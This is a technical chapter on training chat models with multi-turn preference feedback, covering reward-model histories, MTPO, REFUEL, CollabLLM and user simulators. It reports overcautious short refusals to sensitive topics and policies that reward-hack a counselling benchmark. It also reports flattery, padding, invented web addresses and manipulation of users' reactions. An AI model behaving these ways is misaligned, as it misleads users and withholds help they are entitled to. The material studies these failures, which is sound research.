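Anthropic's raters chatted with a model about any task they liked. At each of the model's turns, they saw two replies, from the same model or from two different ones, and picked one. The chosen reply was added to the conversation, and the rater wrote the next message. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons, and the project collected about 162,000 comparisons in total. Raters could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

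A conversation with four comparisons becomes four training examples, whose histories contain zero, one, two and three earlier replies. Lambert describes this "unrolling" as common but warns that it can bias the training data. For instance, long conversations contribute more examples than short ones, and their opening messages are repeated across those examples.

Lambert also asks whether the person who writes the messages should judge the replies, since that might reward sycophancy. Separating the two jobs is difficult when the conversation has to continue in real time. At Anthropic, one person did both. Raters mostly didn't check facts, and they often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. When a reply with an invented address won a comparison, it became part of the history for every later comparison in that conversation.

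Bai and colleagues took 137,000 prompts for policy training from the same conversations by removing the two replies from each comparison and keeping the history. They added 369,000 more by showing a large language model about ten good human queries at a time and having it write others. The policy learned about equally efficiently from both kinds. It wrote a single reply to each prompt, received a score, and moved on to another conversation. Bai and colleagues planned to later train policies over several turns, which would require another model to write the user's messages.

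### The same format in later systems

Two other early chat systems also scored individual replies. DeepMind's Sparrow (2022) received its reward at the end of each reply, but its developers added the policy's replies to the pool of conversation histories during training, so the policy had to continue conversations it had partly written. For Llama 2-Chat (2023), Meta's raters wrote a message and chose between two replies, much as Anthropic's had. Meta's reward models took in the reply and the earlier turns and returned one score.

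The format had changed little by 2025, as a well-documented recipe from NVIDIA shows. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons, with an average of 3.5 turns of context. Three to five people compared each pair, judging only the last reply in each conversation. The reward model, built from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, produced its score at the token that ends the reply. The researchers then trained a policy on prompts from the reward model's own training set. The policy's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, rose from 8.29 to 9.24 out of 10.

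The conversation histories in this dataset are partly artificial. The user messages came from people's conversations with ChatGPT, but the researchers wanted no ChatGPT text in the data, so they had other models rewrite the assistant's earlier replies. Raters saw only the rewritten version. A user's follow-up may therefore refer to something missing from the new reply, such as a line in a poem that the user is complaining about.

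Some newer reward models write out their reasoning, but they also judge replies to only one request at a time. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) takes the conversation history, the new request and two candidate replies. It describes the strengths and weaknesses of each reply, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and ranks the pair on a six-point scale. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same format to compare every pair of replies that the policy samples for a prompt, which would take 120 comparisons for 16 replies. For spoken conversations, *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward model that compares the policy's reply with a reference reply to the same history.

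### What this treatment assumes

Training in this way maximises the average of r(x,y), where x comes from a fixed collection of histories and y from the policy. This objective treats the history as fixed, although a deployed policy writes half of it. It also leaves out the user's next message, because the reward model scores the reply before the user can respond. It assumes that the reply raters prefer now is also best for the rest of the conversation.

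These assumptions do little harm when a request stands alone, such as one to translate a single sentence, but they are riskier when a reply's effects are delayed.

How developers collect comparisons can relax the last assumption slightly. Anthropic's raters chose the reply they would continue the conversation with, so they had some reason to prefer one that would make the rest of the conversation more useful. NVIDIA's raters judged the last reply in a conversation that someone else had started and nobody would continue.

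### Histories drift as well as replies

As a policy changes, so do its replies, and in a conversation those replies become part of the history for the next turn. The reward model must therefore score replies and histories that are both unfamiliar. Training on a fixed set of prompts hides the change in histories, because older models wrote the earlier replies in those prompts.

The usual KL penalty doesn't measure this change either, since it covers only the reply being scored. Suppose each of a policy's replies has an average KL divergence of 10 from what the starting policy would have written in the same conversation. If users respond to a given conversation the same way under either policy, these divergences add up, so by the fourth turn the history alone has a KL divergence of 30 from the histories the starting policy would have produced.

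Bai and colleagues saw signs of this in their final models. Raters chatted with versions of the policy saved at several points in training, and the improvement was much smaller than the reward model had predicted. The predictions came from held-out prompts, where the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the raters' chats the versions being tested wrote every reply.

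To find the cause, the researchers used the same reward model to score the replies from the raters' chats. Its average scores there were much closer to the raters' judgments, so the difference in conversations explained a significant part of the overestimate. The rest had other causes, such as errors in the reward model. The raters' messages may also have differed from those in the held-out prompts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy's own earlier replies.

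*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested policies and found a much smaller effect. It built conversations of up to eight user messages and evaluated only the final reply. Replacing the assistant's earlier replies, written by a GPT-4 model, with ones from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo changed none of the scores of six related models by more than 2 points. But each user message was a complete request that made sense without the earlier turns, and a bad earlier reply would matter more if the user were building on it.

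New comparisons can bring conversation histories up to date, as Anthropic's weekly updates did. Prompt collections often stay in use much longer than the models that helped write them. *Rufus-Air* (2026) took its prompts for this stage of training from HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's 2022 data, and paired them with a recent reward model. Any earlier replies kept in those prompts came from models that were four years old.

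### Dialogues that get better and dialogues that get worse

The histories in training conversations would differ from those in live ones even if the same policy wrote both, because raters chose which replies stayed in the training conversations. In the helpfulness version of Anthropic's task, raters picked the better reply. In the red-team version, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from there.

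Suppose that 20% of a model's replies are bad and that raters always spot the difference. In the helpfulness version, a bad reply enters the history only if both options are bad, which happens 4% of the time. In the red-team version, one bad option is enough, which happens 36% of the time. By the fourth turn, there are three earlier replies:

| Source of the history | Chance that an earlier reply is bad | Chance that at least one of three is bad |
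|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 4% | 12% |
| The policy chatting normally | 20% | 49% |
| Red-team comparisons | 36% | 74% |

In this example, helpfulness comparisons rarely show what a good reply looks like after the assistant has made a mistake, though a deployed policy often needs to write one. Red-team comparisons include many conversations that have gone wrong, but the reward model mainly learns from them which replies are worse.

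Bai and colleagues thought this difference caused "subtle problems" in training. A short refusal was enough for a high harmlessness score, which helps explain why some of their policies overreacted to sensitive topics. They wanted the policy to act more like a "hostage negotiator", who explains why a request is harmful and tries to change the person's mind. But after the first turn, the data contained no examples of sophisticated replies to harmful requests. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

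They advised other developers to let conversations continue from the better reply. But developers then see less of what happens when a user leads the model astray. This approach can also confuse raters, some of whom made mistakes in early trials when they had to provoke harm and then choose the least harmful reply.

### Histories that are cut short or ignored

A reward model can use only the part of the conversation that fits into its input. Anthropic trained most of its reward models on inputs of at most 1,024 tokens and the final version on inputs of up to 2,048. The researchers thought the longer limit might make training on long conversations more stable. Wang and colleagues limited the context in NVIDIA's dataset to 2,000 words.

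Suppose a user asking for a cake recipe mentions a nut allergy early in a long conversation, and a rater rejects a reply that includes almonds. If a program drops the oldest messages to make room, the reward model is trained on the rater's choice without the message that explains it, and may learn that people dislike almonds. Leaving long conversations out of the data avoids such misleading examples, but then the reward model gets no training on long conversations.

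A reward model can also receive the whole history and make little use of it. *Poolwise* gives some evidence that reward models don't ignore the prompt entirely. When it paired replies with their own prompts and with others, reward models scored the original pairing highest 94% to 97% of the time, compared with about 20% by chance. But mismatched replies are easy to recognise. On reasoning problems, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that reward models depended more on whether a solution was internally coherent than on whether it answered the question.

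In a conversation, both candidate replies are usually on topic, and the difference may lie in one detail from several turns back. For example, if the user mentioned an allergy earlier and the replies suggest different toppings, developers can delete the allergy from the history and score both replies again. If the gap between the scores doesn't change, the reward model wasn't using the allergy.

### Tests on multi-turn data

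Bai and colleagues found that reward model accuracy on their own conversation data was somewhat higher for the first reply and nearly constant across later turns. This is reassuring for short chats, but the test conversations came from the same models and raters as the training data.

Accuracy can fall sharply as inputs get longer. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models as judges of pairs of answers, with 150 examples at each range of lengths. The best was almost 100% accurate on questions about documents under 1,000 tokens. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below the 50% that guessing would achieve. Part of the drop came from judges that stopped following the required output format. The inputs were documents and reasoning problems, so chats of the same length might be easier or harder.

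The same group tested longer conversations in *MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026). An assistant kept a running summary of a conversation, and 13 language models judged which of two series of summaries was better. In the worse series, the assistant had skipped updating the summary for some turns.

| Judge | Multi-turn dialogue | Long-form writing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.3% | 87.1% |
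| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.1% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.0% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.6% | 44.4% |

Guessing would get 50%, but scores can be lower because the benchmark counts unreadable verdicts as wrong. With one of the two memory systems, no judge got more than 46% right when both series led to a correct final answer. Evaluating an assistant's notes on a conversation, as these judges did, is a different task from choosing its next reply, but the results suggest that even strong models can fail to notice when information from a long history has been lost.

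Combining reward models into an ensemble may not solve the problem. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) built a test from MT-Bench's 80 sets of prompts and found it harder for reward models than a similar test of helpfulness. An ensemble of three reward models brought no clear improvement.

One likely weakness is the training data, in which most pairs have a single turn or differ only in the last reply. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, created pairs that differ over several turns. For each pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro played both user and assistant in two conversations with the same beginning. In one, a hidden instruction at each turn made the assistant answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked. They added 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture.

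To test it, they used the reward model to choose the best of two, four or eight replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as judge, preferred the resulting conversations to those chosen by a reward model trained only on the ordinary pairs, and the advantage generally grew with the number of replies. Accuracy on RewardBench also rose, from 85.7% to 87.2%. But Gemini 1.5 Pro had also written the new training data and played the user, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases. The experiment also had no control reward model trained on 31,000 extra ordinary pairs.

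Results for policies trained directly on comparisons are mixed. *AIR* (2025) found that including multi-turn histories in the comparisons raised second-turn MT-Bench scores by only 0.7 points. Graf and colleagues used a more sensitive test, in which a judge compared a model's reply at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request alone. Nine of ten chat models did worse in the conversation. Adding 20,000 synthetic conversations to one policy's DPO data raised the conversational reply's win rate from 35% to 44%.

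A policy can still exploit the reward model when it is trained on conversation histories it helped write. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) first trained a counselling policy to write one reply to each history in a dataset, then let it continue its own conversations with a simulated user. In this second setup, the policy's results on a counselling benchmark improved at first and then declined while its reward kept rising. It had learned some of the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once and presenting questions as lists of options.

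## Rewarding a whole conversation

Suppose a user asks who won the last World Cup, and could mean the men's tournament or the women's. The assistant can guess or ask. In this invented example, success counts 1 and the extra turn costs 0.1:

| | Guess | Ask which one |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the reply by itself | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the user gets the right answer | 50% | 90% |
| Cost of the extra turn | 0 | 0.1 |
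| Average value of the conversation | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A turn-level reward, which scores one reply given the history, is 0.3 higher for guessing than for asking, while a conversation-level reward, which scores the whole dialogue, is 0.3 higher for asking. If the starting policy asks 10% of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy asks about 0.5% of the time under the turn-level reward and 69% under the conversation-level reward.

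Raters who compare a clarifying question with a direct answer, without seeing the rest of the conversation, have some reason to prefer the answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why language models seldom ask clarifying questions. They tried labelling replies by how the conversation continued. They took search questions that had several accepted answers and had a language model play one user for each answer. If the policy asked a clarifying question, each simulated user responded and the policy then answered. The preferred reply was the one that satisfied the most users, with ties going to the direct answer. Training on these labels improved the match between the policy's answers and the expected ones by 4% to 5% over standard labels, for three base models.

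In the example, guessing would be better than asking if the guess were right more than 80% of the time. Asking also helps only if the policy can use the answer. If the policy succeeded just 55% of the time after asking, the question would be worth 0.45, less than the guess. The value of a reply therefore depends on the policy that continues the conversation.

### Conversations as a decision process

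A conversation-level preference is a judgement that one complete conversation is better than another that began with the same prompt. To train on such preferences, researchers treat a conversation as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- The state is everything said so far.
- The action is the policy's next reply.
- The transition is the user's next message, which is uncertain and depends on the reply.
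- The reward comes at the end, as a score or a comparison.

The value of a reply is the average final reward if the policy gives that reply and then continues as usual. The average is over the policy's later replies and the user's messages.

*Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, distinguishes this setting from static dialogue data, where the later messages are fixed in advance. The two-turn test MT-Bench is largely static, because its second question is the same whatever the model answered to the first. A clarifying question can't help the model there, because nobody answers it.

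### Assigning credit to turns

A judgement of a finished conversation doesn't show which turns earned it. Suppose the policy asks a useful question, adds an irrelevant warning in its next reply, and then gives the right answer. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing users' emotions, points out that standard GRPO gives every turn the same credit. If the conversation is rewarded, the warning therefore becomes more likely along with the question.

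This error averages out over many conversations, because irrelevant warnings also appear in conversations that fail, but averaging takes a lot of data. If ten turns contribute equally and independently to the final score, each accounts for only 10% of the variation in it. The other 90% is noise when estimating whether that turn helped.

Asking raters to judge each turn by its long-term effect doesn't solve the problem. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that a rater can't easily tell whether a clarifying question was a good idea without seeing how the user responds and what the policy does with the response. They also give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price, which looks like a mistake at that turn but may lead to a better sale.

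### Multi-turn Preference Optimization

Shani and colleagues developed Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which learns from comparisons of complete conversations and works out the credit for each turn. It has five steps:

1. Before training the policy, fit a preference model to comparisons of complete conversations.
2. Draw a prompt and let the current policy hold two separate conversations that start from it.
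3. Use the preference model to estimate each conversation's chance of winning.
4. Train a second network to predict that chance at every turn, from the conversation so far.
5. Make replies more likely if they improved the predicted outcome and less likely if they worsened it, with a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

Suppose the predicted chance of winning rises from 50% to 65% after a clarifying question, then stays at 65% after an irrelevant warning. The question gets credit for 15 percentage points and the warning gets none.

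Comparing the policy's conversations with its own is called self-play. As in the method of Munos and colleagues, the goal is a Nash equilibrium, but here whole conversations compete instead of single replies. The value of a reply is

average probability that the finished conversation beats one of the policy's own − α × KL divergence from this turn onwards

where α is the weight of the KL penalty. The opposing conversation starts from the original prompt, not from the turn in question. A policy that blunders early and then makes the best of it therefore still loses to one that avoided the blunder.

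Shani and colleagues prove that after t updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium policy and the current one is at most

32HQ² / (α²(t + 1))

where H is the number of turns and Q is a limit on the size of the values. With ten turns, α at 0.1 and Q at 1, it takes about 32,000 updates to bring this limit down to 1. The proof assumes exact values and a separate probability for every reply in every state, which no language model has. It also concerns the equilibrium of the preference model used in training. If that model misjudges conversations, MTPO converges to a policy that suits its mistakes.

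The main experiment trained a teacher to hold conversations with a simulated student. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the example dialogues and supplied the preferences. For comparison, the researchers trained one policy on judgements of single replies (single-turn RLHF) and another on a Bradley-Terry reward model for whole conversations (multi-turn RLHF). The MTPO results are for a variant that samples its conversations from a blend of the current and reference policies. Gemini Ultra judged 1,000 conversations for each comparison:

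| Comparison | Win rate, 770 million parameters | Win rate, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

Another baseline labelled single replies by continuing the conversation from each and comparing the endings. MTPO also beat this baseline, winning about 60% of comparisons judged by a smaller model. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date because they reflect how the old policy would have continued the conversation.

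Since Gemini supplied the preferences and judged the results, the table shows how well each method learned to match Gemini's preferences about teaching. A second experiment had an objective reward, the price a car dealer gets from a simulated customer. Training directly on the price scored 58.4, and MTPO scored 57.1 when trained only on comparisons based on the price. With models fitted to a fixed set of comparisons, MTPO scored 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF scored 53.2.

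A method that wins more comparisons doesn't always produce better conversations on average. In the World Cup example, a conversation scores 1 if it succeeds with a guess and 0.9 if it succeeds after a question. If raters always choose the higher-scoring conversation, guessing wins 55% of the time, because it wins narrowly whenever both succeed or both fail. A method that maximises wins would learn to guess, although asking scores 0.8 on average and guessing 0.5. If raters followed the Bradley-Terry model, they would often overlook a difference of 0.1 and would prefer the conversation with the question 57% of the time.

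### REFUEL

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduces REFUEL, a method that isolates the effect of one turn by replaying the conversation from that point. In each round, the current policy talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. The policy then writes two replies to the same history and continues each conversation to the end. A reward model scores both complete conversations, and the difference between the scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the two replies.

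REFUEL adjusts the policy to match that difference. For replies y and y′ that led to final scores r and r′, the loss is

[β log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − β log(π(y′) / π_t(y′)) − (r − r′)]²

where π_t is the policy at the start of the round. As in DPO, taking a difference removes the term Z(x), so the method doesn't need a second network to predict values.

A single pair can favour the worse choice. In the World Cup example, the question may fail while the guess happens to be right, which gives a difference of −1.1. But REFUEL uses a squared loss, which is lowest at the average difference, here 0.3 in favour of asking. It would therefore learn to ask even if guessing won more of the individual comparisons.

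The researchers tested it on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama 3 8B as the policy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the user and ArmoRM as the reward model. They compared it with versions of REBEL, which uses the same kind of loss for single turns. GPT-4 compared each policy's conversations with the starting policy's, and the table gives the average win rate over the five turns:

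| Source of the conversation histories | Training on the last turn only | Training on every turn |
|---|---|---|
| Existing dataset | 51.5% | 54.2% |
| Current policy and simulated user | 54.2% | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

Using the policy's own histories and training for later turns each seem to help, by similar amounts. The policy trained on the last turn of existing conversations did best on the first turn (60.0%) but fell to 48.4% by the fifth, while REFUEL went from 55.2% to 58.6%. With 500 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

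In another test, with the user's questions fixed in advance, REFUEL had the highest win rate on the UltraInteract dataset, 79.6% against 73.4% for the next best method. A method trained only on last turns had a higher reward model score than REFUEL, 0.93 against 0.87, but a lower win rate of 70.4%.

REFUEL's guarantee compares the trained policy only with policies whose conversations the current policy already covers. If a better policy always asks for clarification and the current one asks in only one of 10,000 conversations, that difference alone makes the error term in the guarantee 100 times larger.

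### CollabLLM

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, also judge a reply by simulating what follows it. The score is the average, over several simulated continuations, of

task success − a charge for length + an AI judge's rating of the interaction

Task success might mean that the final code passes its tests. GPT-4o-mini plays a user with a goal that the policy doesn't see. Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of computation, so the researchers simulated only one to three turns ahead and found that two gave a good balance between computation and results. They used the method's scores to train Llama 3.1 8B with PPO and DPO. The method needs no separate reward model.

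In one case, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. One reply gave code at once, but the code also removed punctuation and common words that the user wanted to keep. Another reply first asked about the user's preferences, which led to a correct program. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code, but the questions scored much higher when replies were scored by looking two or three turns ahead.

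The best DPO version solved 16.5% of the maths problems, compared with 12.5% for the original model when prompted to ask questions. In document writing, similarity to the target article rose only from 35.0 to 36.8, but the interaction rating, which was part of the reward, rose from 62 to 92. The policy also learned to ask too often. On a different set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%.

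Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the original model, or the original model with the prompt to ask questions. Each conversation lasted at least eight turns. Compared with the original model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%, though some users complained that it asked for information they had already given. Neither of the other two assistants had been trained on the same tasks with a turn-level reward, so we can't tell from this study how much of the improvement came from looking ahead.

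### Simulated users and real ones

These methods use a simulator in place of the user, as well as a reward model in place of the human judge. If the simulator is wrong about how users respond, even a perfectly accurate reward model will be scoring conversations that real users would not have.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people, all using the same AI agent, on 165 customer-service tasks such as changing a flight. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. Simulators tended to give all the relevant details at the start. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators politely tried another approach. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

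Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, report a larger gap between simulated and human users for a newer agent, GPT-5.5, which succeeded 82% to 84% of the time when frontier models played the users. For human users they give 63.6%, the same figure as the earlier study. If they took it from that study, which used GPT-5.2 as the agent, some of the gap is due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent.

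More capable models do not reliably make better simulated users, and instructions to act like a person may not help. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings, GPT-5-mini became more realistic in some respects, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 on a sample of 50 tasks. Training a simulator can also go wrong because the reward is only a proxy for realistic behaviour. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) notes that a simulator rewarded for covering the user's task can put the whole task into its first message, so its training method also rewards natural behaviour.

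*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable to simulators, calling them an effective, low-cost substitute for people when evaluating assistants. Training is more demanding than evaluation, though, because a policy in training can adapt to how the simulator behaves. In evaluation, a simulator that makes every assistant look better can still rank them correctly.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much this matters by changing only the simulator. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with the same algorithm and the same AI judges. One copy talked to a language model told to play a user. Another talked to a version of that model fine-tuned on real users' messages. The researchers then tested the assistants with both simulators and with people:

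| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with fine-tuned simulator | People preferred it to the starting assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assistant | 68.5 | 60.9 | |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points when that simulator played the user and by 12 when the other simulator did, but made no detectable difference when the users were people. The human results come from 283 participants, with margins of error of about 4 points. Training with a larger role-playing model did not significantly improve the assistant, but training with a larger model fine-tuned on real messages did. In a related comparison, the disadvantage of training with a role-playing simulator grew as conversations got longer.

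These results seem to conflict with CollabLLM's success, since it also used a role-playing simulator. The tasks may explain part of the difference. CollabLLM was trained on document writing and then helped people write documents, whereas Suh and colleagues trained on general conversations and tested on writing. They also had people choose between two replies at every turn and continue from the chosen one. Neither assistant controlled the course of a conversation, so the study may have understated the benefit of planning ahead.

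A simulator fitted to real conversations can go out of date, just as a reward model can. The fine-tuned simulator was trained on people's conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the new policy's questions are unlike any in those conversations, the training data contains little evidence of how people would respond. Suh and colleagues suggest refitting the simulator while the policy is being trained, or starting short simulations from real conversations so that errors have less time to build up.

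Phan and colleagues trained their user simulator, MIMESIS, on human conversations and people's own accounts of what they were thinking. They also rewarded it for 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as changing requirements or not answering a clarifying question. Agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 across eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The MIMESIS-trained agents also did better with all nine simulators used for testing, none of which was used in training. This is good evidence that they had not merely adapted to one simulator, but all nine might differ from people in the same way.

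### How the two stand-ins' errors combine

Errors in the simulator and the reward model can each be harmless alone but harmful together. In the World Cup example, suppose the simulated user always answers the clarifying question, but only 60% of real users do. The policy has to guess when a user doesn't answer. Suppose also that the reward model subtracts 0.1 for the extra turn, although being asked is actually 0.3 worse for users. Guessing is still worth 0.5.

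| Errors in the training setup | True value of asking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.80 |
| Simulator overstates how often users answer | 0.64 |
| Reward model understates the cost of being asked | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.44 |

Asking is still the right choice if only the simulator or only the reward model is wrong, but if both are wrong, training teaches the policy to ask when it should guess. Developers who tested the simulator with a perfect reward model, and the reward model with real users, would see no reason in either test to change the policy's behaviour.

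The errors are especially likely to reinforce each other if similar language models simulate the user and rate the conversation. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users were too cooperative and rated the interaction too generously. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% for how human the agent seemed, though it was slightly too strict about whether the agent had completed the task.

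Replacing the AI judge with a fixed rule led to different errors. The benchmark checks whether the agent left the customer database in the expected state. Of the conversations that failed this check, people judged 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful.

Some methods from 2026 assign credit to individual turns by having the user simulator do part of the judging. *EIBench* rewards each reply for improving the simulated user's emotional state. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) credits each turn based on the simulated user's next reaction and also rewards the final result. Phan and colleagues turn the simulator's private reasoning and next message into written guidance on each reply, which raised their agents' average score from 29.5 to 31.1.

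This feedback is easy to collect and is assigned to the right turn, but it makes training depend more heavily on the simulator. If simulated users calm down too easily after an apology, training includes too many conversations in which apologies work, and the policy also receives too much reward for each apology. Rewarding a policy for the user's next reaction also encourages it to influence that reaction by any means that works, including the manipulation that Williams and colleagues observed.

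### What it costs to have people judge conversations

People could do both jobs, but it would be expensive. Wu and colleagues paid $10 for each conversation in their user study, and the average conversation lasted 28.4 minutes. At that rate, one comparison costs $20 and takes nearly an hour if the same person holds both conversations. In the World Cup example, raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model prefer asking 57% of the time. Reliably distinguishing that from an even split would take about 400 comparisons, or $8,000 and 380 hours, and would settle only one choice in one kind of situation. Turn-level comparisons are much cheaper because a single conversation yields several.

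Having people read finished conversations would be faster, but readers may not know what the user wanted. If a simulator wrote the user's messages, readers also can't correct its mistakes about what users would do.

Zhou and colleagues also had three groups of people attempt the same tasks. After sorting the tasks by difficulty, they found that the agent's success rate differed between groups by about 8 percentage points on average. The closest simulator differed from people by about 10 points. Some of the apparent error in simulators may therefore be variation among people. Three conversations per task are too few to measure that variation well.

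They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject area and both easy and hard cases. Developers can then check whether the agents that did best with simulated users also do best with real ones.

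## How reward model errors appear in a trained model's behaviour

A trained policy may flatter users, pad its answers or apologise needlessly because the reward model mispredicted which replies raters would choose, or because it correctly predicted that raters would wrongly prefer such replies. Predicting raters' choices more accurately corrects the behaviour only in the first case.

Suppose a user shares a business plan that rests on a false belief about tax, and the policy can either praise the plan or point out the mistake. Experts who check the facts prefer the praise 30% of the time. The raters who supplied the training data prefer it 60% of the time, but the reward model predicts that they prefer it 80% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to the praise scoring 0.85 points below the correction for the experts, 0.41 above it for the raters, and 1.39 above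 it for the reward model. A reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would remove 0.98 points of the error, but it would still score the praise above the correction.

Earlier examples include both kinds of error. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model mispredicted people when it undervalued shortened summaries, because people liked the shorter versions. Anthropic's raters, by contrast, did choose replies with web addresses that didn't work. The policy receives only a score, so developers can't tell from its behaviour which kind of error caused a bad habit. To find out, they have to show raters the same pairs of replies and then have someone check the raters' choices.

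### How training magnifies a small bias

Suppose the starting policy gives a flattering reply half as often as a plain one, and the reward model scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty then gives these shares of the probability that the two replies have between them:

| β | Flattering reply | Plain reply |
|---|---|---|
| *Starting policy* | 33% | 67% |
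| 1 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% |

A much smaller bias can have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider two replies that raters would otherwise choose equally often. If a bias raises the rate at which they choose one of them from 50% to 53%, a reward model that fits the new figure exactly scores that reply 0.12 points higher than the other. If the starting policy gives both replies equally often, the optimal policy gives the favoured one 53% of the time when β is 1, matching the raters' split. The share rises to 77% when β is 0.1 and to over 99% when β is 0.02, the value used in InstructGPT.

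A biased score can also look accurate before training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with three possible replies. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a feature that raters' choices rewarded but that has no value to users:

| Reply | Starting probability | True acceptability | Worthless feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
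| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The reward correlates positively with acceptability among the starting policy's replies, and it correctly ranks about 92% of pairs of different replies. But the bad reply has the highest reward, so as β approaches zero, the policy comes to give only that reply, and average acceptability falls from 0.743 to 0.4.

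This happens only under strong optimisation. When β is 0.05, average acceptability rises to 0.86 because training mostly replaces mediocre replies with good ones. Acceptability is still 0.78 when β is 0.01, and it falls below its starting value only when β is under about 0.008. The bad reply scores only 0.02 points higher than the good one, so the penalty has to be very weak before that difference matters. A larger scoring error would start to do harm at a higher β.

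### Length

Longer replies are the best-documented result of training on a reward model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in 7-billion-parameter Llama models, using three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and synthetic preferences between replies in conversations (RLCD). PPO raised the average reply length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 257 on Stack and 59 to 94 on RLCD.

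"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" measured how much of the increase in reward came from length by grouping replies of similar length and comparing rewards before and after training within each group. Gains within these groups made up only 2% of the total increase on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD, and 53% on Stack, where replies were already close to the length limit. The 2% is uncertain because PPO had made WebGPT answers so long that few were similar in length to the earlier ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept more of the lengths similar, the WebGPT figure was 15%.

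Singhal and colleagues then discarded the reward model and rewarded replies only for being close to a target length, which they set above the starting average. A simulated panel of human judges, made from language models, compared each policy with the supervised model it started from:

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
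| PPO with the length reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight supervised replies | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The last row suggests that length alone does not explain the judges' preferences. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight replies from the supervised model were longer on average than replies from the policy trained on length, but they won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the policy has to add content to make its replies longer. Some of the extra length may therefore have been useful.

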